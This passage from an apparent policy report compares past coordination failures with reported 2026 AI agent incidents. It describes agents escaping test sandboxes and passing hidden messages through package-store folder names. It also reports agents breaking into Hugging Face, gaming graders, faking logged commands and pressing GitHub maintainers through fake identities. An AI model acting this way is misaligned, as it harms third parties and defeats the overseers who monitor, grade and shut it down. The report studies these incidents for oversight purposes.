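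Part of the problem was that early action has obvious drawbacks, while its benefits are hard to see. If a government closes schools and the outbreak stays small, voters may conclude that it overreacted. The 9/11 Commission had noticed the same difficulty with terrorism. It observed that a major effort is hardest to organise while a problem still looks minor, and that by the time everyone sees the danger it may be too late.

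The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response noted in its *Second report* (2021) that the COVID-19 outbreak began at a time of great geopolitical tension, which weakened the international response. WHO had no power to make governments follow its advice. In its main report, *COVID-19* (2021), the Panel concluded that existing public and private institutions had failed to protect people and would not prevent another pandemic unless they changed.

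### Three kinds of failure

The three cases would have gone differently if one capable official had received every relevant record in time. The main failure before September 11 was that nobody put the facts together. In late August 2001, an official with all the records could have seen that a man linked to the Cole bombing was in the United States and that a suspected extremist was learning to fly a 747. This might not have revealed the plot, but it would have justified an urgent search.

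In the summer of 2020, the same official would have had much less to work with. The SolarWinds hackers had left traces in network records, but nobody had recognised these as signs of an attack, and some organisations had kept no logs. Sending all the existing reports to one office would not have helped much, because no one reported the tampered updates until a company went looking and found them.

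In February 2020 the official would have learned almost nothing new, because governments already knew that a dangerous disease was spreading between people and across borders. They did not act on that knowledge quickly enough.

These failures need different remedies. A shared database or a joint centre could help when organisations hold related facts that nobody has put together, provided that staff understand what the law lets them share. When nobody has detected an intrusion, organisations need better logs and people who search for intruders before an alarm goes off. These measures would not have done much about the delay in responding to COVID-19 in February 2020, when governments needed either a reason to accept the drawbacks of acting early or a prior commitment that was hard to abandon.

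That last problem most weakens the case for relying on advance planning, because the International Health Regulations already provided a common alarm and a procedure for raising it. Each government still decided for itself when to act.

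## Past successes, and how far the historical comparisons hold

Joint responses to a spreading threat have also worked, at least in part. In 2009 an informal group of companies and researchers cut off a computer worm's author from most of the machines the worm had infected. In 2003 health authorities stopped SARS within months. Like the three failures, these cases are at best evidence about level 1, and both responses succeeded partly because of the nature of the threat.

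### The Conficker worm

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. It appeared on 21 November 2008 and got into Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier, but many owners had not installed the patch. The main account of what followed is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a "Lessons Learned" report commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security.

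The worm did little damage by itself. It waited for instructions, which could have told millions of computers to send spam, steal data or attack a target together. A fixed address for these instructions would have been easy to block, so the author used a changing one. SRI International, an American research institute that took the program apart, found that it worked out its list of addresses from the date:

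1. Each day, every infected computer calculates the same 250 domain names (internet addresses such as example.com).
2. The author does the same calculation and registers one of the names.
3. The author puts new instructions at that address.
4. The infected computers try the names on the list until they find the instructions.
5. They check the author's cryptographic signature, so nobody else can take them over by registering a name.

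Defenders could do the calculation too. If they registered all 250 names first, the computers would find no instructions, but the author needed only one name they had missed. The defenders could also direct the names to their own servers and record which machines were infected.

The security firm FireEye had tried this in November 2008 against Srizbi, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. It worked for about two weeks, until the firm could no longer afford the registrations and the criminals regained control.

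The effort against Conficker nearly ended the same way. A company called Support Intelligence was paying to register 500 domain names a day, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), by a member of ICANN's security staff. ICANN coordinates the internet's naming system. In late January 2009, Microsoft asked Neustar, which ran the .biz addresses, for help, and Neustar asked ICANN to waive its fees. ICANN had never received such a request but agreed.

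The people involved met in Atlanta in early February, at a conference on threats to the domain name system. China's registry soon agreed to block the worm's .cn domains. By the time the Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February, it had registered every domain the worm would try for the next ten days.

### From 250 names to 50,000

Four days later, researchers identified a version of the worm that could receive updates without using the list of domain names. Another version, usually called Conficker C, followed within weeks. It was programmed to generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April, with more than 100 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. SRI International thought this might be "a direct retort" to the group's blocking.

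Suppose the group blocked each name with an independent probability of 0.9999. Its chance of a perfect day would be

0.9999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.975 with 250 names, and 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007 with 50,000.

The group would go from missing at least one name about one day in forty to missing at least one almost every day. But each miss would also be less useful to the author, because each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. Through a single missed name, the author would reach about 1% of the computers that day, when before it could have been nearly all of them.

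The group now had less than three weeks to bring in registries from over 100 countries. Some registries wanted a court order first, and Piscitello points out that even one day's delay matters when the list of names changes daily. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it, but most cooperated. On 1 April, after much alarmed press coverage, the group blocked all the names and nothing happened.

A week later the author reached infected computers by another route. Conficker C let them pass files directly to each other, and the author used this to install a spam program and fake anti-virus software. SRI International found that the defenders had no comparable way to interfere with this network. But only about a million computers had upgraded to version C, some of them because the group had missed two names in March. Several million others still ran the older versions, which depended on the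 list.

### What the group achieved

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Conficker Working Group. All but one considered the group at least a qualified success at slowing the worm and keeping its author from using it for a major attack. They were much harsher about the group's efforts to clean infected computers, which one called an "absolute failure". Piscitello cites an estimate that about seven million machines were still infected in October 2009. Nobody had publicly identified the author, although Microsoft had offered a reward of $250,000.

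Attribution failed completely, but the group didn't need it to block the names. The group also had no formal power to give orders. Registries sometimes took down websites without a regulator's approval. In a few cases the sites were legitimate, and the group quickly restored them after their owners complained. One member called the group a "coalition of the willing" whose members would have quit if anyone had tried to force them.

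Another member summed up the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". That is a little unfair, because the government had funded SRI's research and an FBI agent attended the Atlanta meeting. But members complained that officials took information from the group and gave little back, and the government's computer emergency team did not join the mailing list until mid-March. President Obama later described the federal response as disorganised. Some members wanted more help from Washington, while others worried that letting it lead would politicise cooperation with other countries. Conficker is therefore good evidence that companies and technical bodies can coordinate across borders, but not that governments can.

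The favourable verdict also comes largely from the people who did the work, and they reviewed a draft of the report. Blocking the names clearly closed off one route for instructions, but it is much harder to know whether it prevented a disaster. The Rendon Group itself says the author did not seem to have tried very hard, and interviewees thought a determined author would have found a gap. The publicity may have scared the author off, or the author may never have planned anything worse than fraud.

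### SARS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a coronavirus disease that can cause severe pneumonia. The first known patient fell ill in China on 16 November 2002, and travellers began to carry the virus around the world in late February 2003. WHO alerted countries in mid-March. On 5 July it announced that all known chains of transmission between people had been broken (WHO, *Disease Outbreak News*, 2003). Containment came less than four months after the alert (Public Health Agency of Canada, *SARS Situation Update and Continuing National Surveillance*, 2003).

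WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) gives a final count of 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths, meaning 9.6% of patients died. Some older accounts give higher numbers. CDC, the US public health agency, reported 8,427 cases and 813 deaths in July 2003, before Taiwan discarded 325 of its cases.

Doctors had no vaccine or effective drug for SARS. They contained it by finding and isolating patients, quarantining their close contacts and improving infection control in hospitals, according to the review *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003*. Checking travellers at borders found few cases.

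These methods were simple but left little room for error. Taiwan found only 23 probable cases in its first month. Then a lapse at one hospital in mid-April let the disease spread into the community, and Taiwan ended up with the third-largest outbreak in the world. The authorities regained control by improving monitoring, tightening hospital procedures and persuading people to check themselves for fever. Worldwide, about a fifth of patients were health workers. WHO's head of communicable diseases, David Heymann, said containment had come "just in time", because every major outbreak had strained local health systems to their limits.

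SARS was also easier to contain because of when patients became infectious. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, studied when isolation and contact tracing are enough to stop an outbreak. Both measures depend on recognising symptoms, so they work best when people become infectious only after they fall ill. According to *Evaluation of Border Entry Screening for Infectious Diseases in Humans*, SARS fitted this pattern very well, since patients were probably most infectious about ten days after their symptoms began and people without symptoms did not appear to spread the virus.

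A short calculation shows how much this matters. Without control measures, each SARS patient infected about three others, according to *Pandemics Throughout History*. Suppose health workers isolate every patient perfectly as soon as symptoms appear. The only infections left are those that happen earlier. For SARS that is close to none. But if 40% of infections happened before symptoms, each patient would still infect

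3 × 0.4 = 1.2 people,

and the outbreak would keep growing despite perfect isolation. The share has to be below one-third for isolation alone to work. The modelling study *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggests that this kind of difference in timing may explain why SARS was far easier to control than COVID-19.

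SARS was contained and COVID-19 became a pandemic, even though China responded faster to COVID-19. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* found that China had used similar measures against SARS, but later and on a smaller scale. China began a nationwide response to SARS only after an outbreak in Beijing in April 2003, about five months after the first case. It took large-scale measures against COVID-19 within two months. Better institutions in China therefore don't explain why SARS was contained, and the result of a response can be a poor guide to the quality of the institutions behind it.

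An AI agent that crashes servers or trips alarms as soon as it enters a network is like SARS, because people can isolate it before it spreads far. The wholesaler's agent is more like COVID-19, because it had reached several organisations before anyone saw a reason to worry.

### How closely the cases resemble an AI

An AI acting across institutions might change its methods, move very fast and run inside the systems people need to respond to it. The five historical cases share these features to different degrees.

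| Case | Did the opponent adapt? | How much time did responders have? | Did they depend on what they were fighting? | Could they learn from an earlier case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 | Yes, al-Qaeda coped when members could not enter the country | About 20 months from the first lead to the attack | No | Yes, from earlier al-Qaeda attacks |
| SolarWinds | Yes, the hackers hid and may have left ways back in | About eight months passed before anyone noticed | Yes, agencies used the tampered software to monitor their networks | Partly, from more ordinary intrusions |
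| Conficker | Yes, within weeks | About ten weeks before the group met | Partly, they worked over the internet, which the worm could have disrupted | Yes, from Srizbi |
| SARS | Not deliberately | About four months from international spread to containment | No, but it infected health workers | Only from other diseases |
| COVID-19 | Not deliberately | A few weeks between the alarm and worldwide spread | No | Yes, from SARS |

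Conficker is the closest comparison because it was software, it ran in millions of copies and its author kept changing it to defeat the response. But the author worked at a human pace, releasing four new versions in the 137 days after the first, an average of one every 34 days. The author also made the mistake of writing the date of 1 April into version C, which gave the group several weeks' notice. If a new version had appeared every day, a group that needed three weeks to organise the registries would have been about twenty versions behind. A level 2 system might be able to work that fast, though nobody has seen one try to.

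The Conficker worm spread much faster than its author worked. According to SRI figures quoted by the Rendon Group, sensors detected about 3,000 infected computers an hour on the evening of 20 November 2008 and 115,000 an hour by nine the next morning, so the hourly count doubled roughly every three hours. Defenders still had ten weeks to get organised, because Conficker infected machines and then mostly waited. They would not have that time against an AI agent that did its damage as it spread.

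The five historical cases are least helpful for judging how institutions would cope if they depended on the system they were trying to contain. Kulveit and colleagues fear a situation in which officials need their opponent's help to read their own records or give orders, and that did not happen in any of the five cases. SolarWinds comes closest, but even there the agencies could disconnect the tampered software. The Conficker group worried that the worm's author was reading its main mailing list, which had grown to at least 300 people, and partly for that reason it split into smaller groups with their own lists. Splitting up would protect a group less well against an AI that already had access to members' email.

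Both sides can learn between episodes. Defenders learned from the failure against Srizbi that no single company could keep paying for registrations, and within three months ICANN had waived its fees. The people who write such programs had also learned, switching from a few dozen fixed addresses to longer, changing lists as defenders got better at blocking addresses.

Learning also takes people who have time for it. Many of the Conficker volunteers had full-time jobs and worked on the worm at night and weekends. When the Rendon Group asked whether they could have handled two such threats at once, one said they would have found a way and another said there was "no chance". A third thought they had already faced two, and that a criminal program called Zeus had grown so large because everyone was working on Conficker. A level 2 system with many copies could cause several emergencies at once,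 on purpose or not.

### Which cases people investigate

Governments hold inquiries after disasters but rarely commission long reports on successes, such as a bank stopping an attack, so the published record makes institutions look worse than they are. The methods that stopped SARS in 2003, for example, also contained a smaller outbreak in 2004 that began with a laboratory infection. *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003* mentions that outbreak in only one sentence of its discussion.

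Reporting failures more often than successes could badly distort the record. Suppose institutions face 1,000 incidents and contain 950 of them. If investigators wrote detailed reports on half of the 50 failures but only 1% of the successes, readers would find 25 failures and about 10 successes. They would conclude that institutions succeed less than 30% of the time, when the true figure is 95%.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because it omits intrusions that nobody discovered. Some apparent successes may be cases where the opponent gave up, as Conficker's author perhaps did. Nobody knows how large these biases are, so we cannot use five famous cases to estimate how often joint responses work.

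The historical cases are much better evidence of how responses fail or succeed than of how often they do. However the cases were selected, an FBI investigator was told to stay out of a search he could lawfully have joined, and registries in dozens of countries blocked the same list of names within weeks. These events show that institutions sometimes fail to share what they know, but can also act together.

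### How far up the scale the cases reach

For level 1, the comparisons are useful and mildly encouraging. People can often stop the agents of 2026 without attribution, as they partly stopped Conficker. They can also usually rely on the developer's records and its ability to shut the agent down, which nobody had against the hijackers, the worm or the viruses. The Conficker case becomes more relevant, and less encouraging, if an agent copies itself to machines that its developer doesn't control, because seven million computers remained infected with Conficker.

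At level 2, the failures are more informative than the successes. If agencies struggle to combine their records about two men who are barely hiding, they will probably find it harder against a system that plants false evidence. But blocking one author who released a new version every month or so is weak evidence that the same people could block a system with the skills of many expert teams. The failures do not prove that institutions would lose, because institutions may have improved since these cases and will have AI of their own.

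None of the five cases is evidence about level 3. Every opponent in them was either human or unable to plan, and people had time to study what went wrong and prepare for the next time. If a level 3 system defeated the first response, people might be unable to investigate the failure or try again.

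## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 showed

The AI agent incidents of 2026 are direct evidence about level 1, unlike past emergencies, which were caused by people and viruses. The evidence is mostly about noticing incidents and sharing information about them. The best documented incident is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers.

### From an impossible task to a break-in

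OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computers. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and bring back a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves it got in. The agents worked in test environments that were meant to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking. However, the agents could fetch software packages from a store inside OpenAI's network, and this became their way out. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

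- **8 July:** Agents start leaving each other messages by creating folders in the package store and using the folder names as text. They also begin to reach the public internet.
- **10 July:** An agent finds the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public data set and posts them for the others.
- **11 July:** Agents upload a booby-trapped data set that makes Hugging Face's servers reveal secret credentials. Later that day they run their own commands on those servers.
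- **12 July:** They gain administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **13 July:** The attack ends.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses a security incident.
- **19 July:** An alarm goes off at OpenAI about unusual activity in its own network.
- **20 July:** OpenAI works out that its agents were probably behind the attack and tells Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.

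The agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also broke into a customer's program at Modal, a cloud company, and stored stolen credentials in someone's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. OpenAI, Hugging Face, Modal and the unnamed company therefore each held part of the evidence.

The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to cheat. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for another way to pass. Within hours they had worked out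 how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed a grader would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how this grader worked.

OpenAI was not using such a grader. The agents could have submitted the flags they had already calculated and received full marks.

### Warnings that people saw

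OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack. In mid-May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other in the package store. The first read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a security tool reported that something was scanning OpenAI's research network for open connections. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the package store as both a message board and a route into the network. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

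On 4 July the agents sent so much traffic to the store that it crashed. The next day, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the weakness. The people who responded on 27 June had seen the agents' message board, but the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not realise that it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day.

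Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed the signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. This resembles the failures before September 11, except that the information got lost inside one company, where secrecy rules between agencies were not a factor.

The hindsight objection has some force here too. Agents often cheat in tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports that METR found more than 100 solutions involving cheating in its own evaluations, so a message board for swapping files could easily have looked like more of the same. The objection is stronger for May than for July, when the agents had taken over part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

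The optimists' argument from discovery depends on people understanding the odd things they notice. OpenAI's staff noticed something odd four times, counting the alarm on 19 July, and only the fourth time led them to the break-in at Hugging Face. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but these were specialists looking at their own company's agents, and people without that expertise, such as bank clerks, would probably do worse.

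### Matching the evidence

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done. Hugging Face's investigation turned up the network name of OpenAI's package store and the account at the unnamed company where the agents had kept stolen credentials. With the other's files, either company could perhaps have linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents, but they did not do so for another three days.

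OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their incidents almost by accident. The alarm on 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of the Hugging Face attack. While cleaning up, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and warned Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of them because its intruder had taken them. It also mentioned the network name and the storage account.

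The two companies needed only a reason to compare two lists, not new technology or legal power. They already knew each other and had good reason to cooperate. In the wholesaler's case, the bank and the foreign health agency would have had neither advantage.

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood the danger. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Finding every copy of the models took longer. OpenAI had reported that all work with the main research model and closely related models was shut down by 23 July, but it found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. OpenAI owned both the models and the servers, so even a shutdown controlled by one company, the "single switch" that optimists hope for, may take more than a week to complete.

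The agents had also left signing keys and code in a part of the package store that anyone on the network could read. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found these and used them to make themselves administrators again. Unlike the SolarWinds hackers, the earlier agents did not need to plan a return, because later agents could use whatever they left behind.

### How the agents worked together

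About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off joined it, so the totals understate how readily agents took part. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out.

Around 95% of the attackers were copies of one research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The near-unanimity on the message board fits the earlier worry that copies of one model may all make the same choice about whether to expose a plot.

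The agents divided the work. One of them, which named itself PHASEONE after its task, had a much larger computing budget than the agent that started the board. PHASEONE handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of these. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE.

Some agents took risks that could benefit only other agents. The agents wanted to know what the grading program did, but each one stopped running when it submitted its answer. One agent therefore suggested leaving behind a "trip-wire", a small script that would detect the grading program and report back to the board. Several agents set one up, even though a faulty trip-wire could make them fail their own tasks. The agent that had invented the trip-wire deleted its own shortly before submitting because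 it judged the risk to its task too high. PHASEONE also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that might ruin their work.

Coordination often went wrong. Agents wrote HOLD to stop others from changing something and VETO to block a plan, but some agents ignored these signals. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Within about an hour, agents were using cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and the group had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

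Institutions have the same difficulties as the AI agents over who is in charge of what and whose word to trust, and they usually take longer to deal with them. Federal agencies that responded to SolarWinds had no shared channel except email, while the AI agents went from a first request for help to more than a thousand messages in three hours. The comparison is a little unfair, since the AI agents had no customers or lawyers, and no secrets to protect from each other.

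The message board is the best evidence so far for the argument that copies of an AI will cooperate better than institutions do. The agents had separate tasks and nobody gave them a common goal, but a shared obstacle was enough to make them cooperate. However, the goal they came to share was narrow and did not last. PHASEONE was interested in Hugging Face's servers because they might control the ExploitGym targets, and appeared to lose interest when other agents found no sign of this. The group also spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist. Copies of one model that have read the same paper can all make the same mistake, which defenders could exploit.

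It is unclear how well Hugging Face would have coped if all the agents had kept running. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at once, including the most important organisers of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process stopped them but do not know what it was. The attack was already winding down when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

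### Investigating agents with agents

The three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not read them all, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They estimate the analysis used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided for free.

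The analysis was unreliable. One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported that an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues think that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most such errors. They found no case of the model lying to them, but could not rule it out. They also warn that the model may have made the agents' teamwork look more impressive than it was.

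This makes the dependence argument stronger than it seemed. Officials can compare records by hand across seven organisations and a few dozen entries, but not across 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages. For now, this is more of an obstacle to understanding an attack than to stopping it. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their cases by matching a few credentials, well before anyone had analysed the message board.

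Even the developer's own records call for some caution. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. They were trying to fool a grader they imagined, not human investigators. All the examples the researchers found were small tests, and an agent could not hide the steps it took to set up the trick. Still, investigators of an AI acting across institutions would rely on the developer's log more than on any other evidence, and level 1 agents have already tampered with such a log.

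OpenAI chose the period this investigation covered, agreed on its questions, and could remove confidential information from the published account. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate. What is known about the missed warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI. Its admissions are credible because a company has little reason to invent its own failures, but there may have been other failures that it did not notice or mention.

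### Intrusions that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company began on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day, the earliest from April. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

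Anthropic had hired a company called Irregular to provide some of its hacking tests. The instructions described the test to the model, Claude, as a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were connected to the internet, and neither company noticed. Claude sometimes found a real target when it looked for the fictional one.

In one test, the invented company had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the systems were real but continued.

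In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, but by then 15 real computers had run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the code stole credentials that Claude then used to get further into that company's systems. Claude had considered whether it was on the real internet and decided it was not, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that someone had staged the environment.

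The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real. Its stopping is encouraging, but Anthropic rightly warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

These break-ins are the clearest evidence for sharing information. Anthropic had held the transcripts for months but searched them only after a rival's public announcement, and the search took two days. The break-ins also show how two organisations working together can both miss a necessary check. Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked whether the machines were online, but neither did.

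### A refusal and a clean-up

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, detected its own incident faster. Between 25 and 28 July it ran a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled and the developers' cyber filters turned off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

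In the worst run, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The Record reports that after another GitHub user publicly identified the code as malware, the agent rewrote its history on the site to remove the evidence.

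The agent used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. This led to its detection on the morning of 28 July, when UK AISI's monitoring raised an alarm about data leaving through Tor. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. UK AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. It published its report on 4 August.

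This incident best supports the optimists. A volunteer who didn't know that a government's test agent was behind the accounts could still see that the code was bad and reject it. UK AISI and GitHub, a public body and a private company, cleaned up together without waiting for a treaty or a new law. The incident also supported the optimists' point that a deceiver has to get past many people.

UK AISI is more cautious about its success, saying that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. Its alarm came from general network monitoring that happened to catch the Tor traffic, and it had no live monitoring of the test itself. An agent using an ordinary connection might have gone on for longer. One agent had also left messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using its accounts. Later agents found and used these,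 so agents in separate runs cooperated here as well, through a public website that UK AISI did not control.

### Who found out, and when

Two other cases involved public bodies that had no part in testing AI. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported incidents, lists a case in which an OpenAI agent doing a research task reportedly gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the reported dates, the agent gained access on 18 June, OpenAI discovered this in August, and OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. If these dates are right, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find the problem and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

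The second is the false murder tip in Philadelphia, which the AI Incident Database also attributes to an Anthropic agent. The police did not know about it from July until October, a delay of at least two months and possibly more than three.

| Case | Who found it | Time until the affected organisation knew about the AI | Who was told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face found the intrusion. OpenAI identified its agents. | 9 days from the start of the attack | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
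| Anthropic's three break-ins, from April | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | About three to four months for the earliest, if Anthropic reached that victim | Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, the public on 30 July |
| UK AISI's test, 25–28 July | A GitHub user spotted the malware. UK AISI identified its agents. | Days | GitHub, affected users and other parties, then the public on 4 August |
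| Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, in August | 84 days, by the reported dates | The Australian government on 10 September |
| Philadelphia police, July | Anthropic | At least two months, possibly more than three | The police in October |

In both cases with short delays, an outsider noticed the attack during or soon after it, and an alarm went off at the organisation running the agents. When the victim saw nothing, the delay lasted months. Police officers had the false tip in their own system the whole time but could not have guessed that it mattered.

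The delays also had different causes. Anthropic took three days to contact the organisations after finding the break-ins, and OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, so the problem in those cases was noticing. In the Medicare case, OpenAI apparently knew for at least ten days before the government did, so better monitoring alone would not have prevented the delay. Rules on who must report what could shorten delays like that one, but they would not help companies notice incidents sooner.

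### How far tests resemble ordinary use

The three cases described in the most detail all happened during hacking tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's models were operating under reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's technical report claims that the protections on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Anthropic says that its normal safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. Both claims are plausible, but neither company is a neutral judge of its own safeguards.

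The agents also had unusual reasons to misbehave. They were told to break into computer systems, many of OpenAI's tasks had no proper solution, and a mistake in some of UK AISI's instructions led agents to infer that they had to go beyond the permitted targets. An agent doing ordinary work, such as collecting invoices, has less reason to steal passwords, so these cases don't show how often agents misbehave in such work.

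But organisations with less expertise than those that ran the tests would probably take longer to notice and understand what their AI agents were doing. The testers know more about agents than almost anyone, and they chose the tasks, owned the machines and kept a transcript of every step. A hospital or a town council that uses an agent has none of these advantages. Even OpenAI needed until 20 July to understand what its agents had been doing since 8 July.

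Incidents also happen outside tests. METR's list includes 24 found in public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use. The Medicare agent was doing research rather than practising an attack.

### What the counts leave out

Nobody knows how many such incidents happened in 2026, because an incident is listed only if people notice it and connect it to an AI. If a company found an intruder in its database, changed its passwords and blamed a criminal, the case would appear in crime figures, if anywhere. The Hugging Face attack might have ended that way if OpenAI had not found the matching credentials.

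The number of known cases also depends on whether companies search their records. Anthropic found all three of its break-ins by reviewing 141,006 old test runs. A company that has never searched its records will report no incidents, even if it had some. Press attention adds another distortion. The AI Incident Database holds twelve reports on Hugging Face, but only one on an OpenAI agent that reportedly broke into an internal chip-design server during a test.

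Published rates are also a poor guide to how likely a customer's agent is to act without authorisation. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of its 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. UK AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122, or about one in 12. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, mainly because UK AISI gave its agents open internet access and a hard task, and counted attempts to deceive people as well as break-ins.

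The delays in the table are probably too short as a guide to the rest. Suppose that 100 incidents happen on the same day, and that people discover half of them after 10 days and the other half after 200. Someone who draws up a table on day 100 will see only the first half and report an average delay of 10 days. The true average is

(50 × 10 + 50 × 200) / 100 = 105 days.

A table from October omits any incident from the summer of 2026 that takes a year to discover. The known incidents are mostly the ones that were easiest to find, and the agents behind them were not usually trying to hide from people. Most of their tricks were meant to fool a grading program. A level 2 system that wanted to avoid its developer's attention would leave fewer clues, so the count would miss more of its actions.

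## Who must tell whom: the law and channels of information sharing

OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened in July 2026 because they chose to compare what they knew. As of December 2026, US law mostly leaves that choice to companies. It protects them when they share certain information about cyber threats, and California requires frontier developers to report the most serious incidents to the state. Companies have no general duty to warn an organisation that an agent has broken into its systems. Legislators wrote these rules with human attackers or present-day AI in mind, so the rules are evidence about level 1.

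### What the 2015 law protects

Suppose the wholesaler's bank wants to warn other banks about forty unusual payments. Its lawyers may worry that sharing information with competitors will lead to an antitrust case, that a customer will sue, or that a regulator will treat the warning as an admission of wrongdoing. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, here called the 2015 sharing law, to remove such worries.

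The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust liability and from some lawsuits when they monitor networks or share information about threats, according to a Congressional Research Service report of the same name (2026). Companies must remove personal information before sharing. CNAS (2026), a Washington policy institute, says that nobody can obtain the shared information through a freedom-of-information request and that regulators cannot use it against the company. Protection from lawsuits is strongest when a company reports through the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. Companies can choose whether to take part, but federal agencies must share what they know with each other and with the private sector in good time, according to Lawfare.

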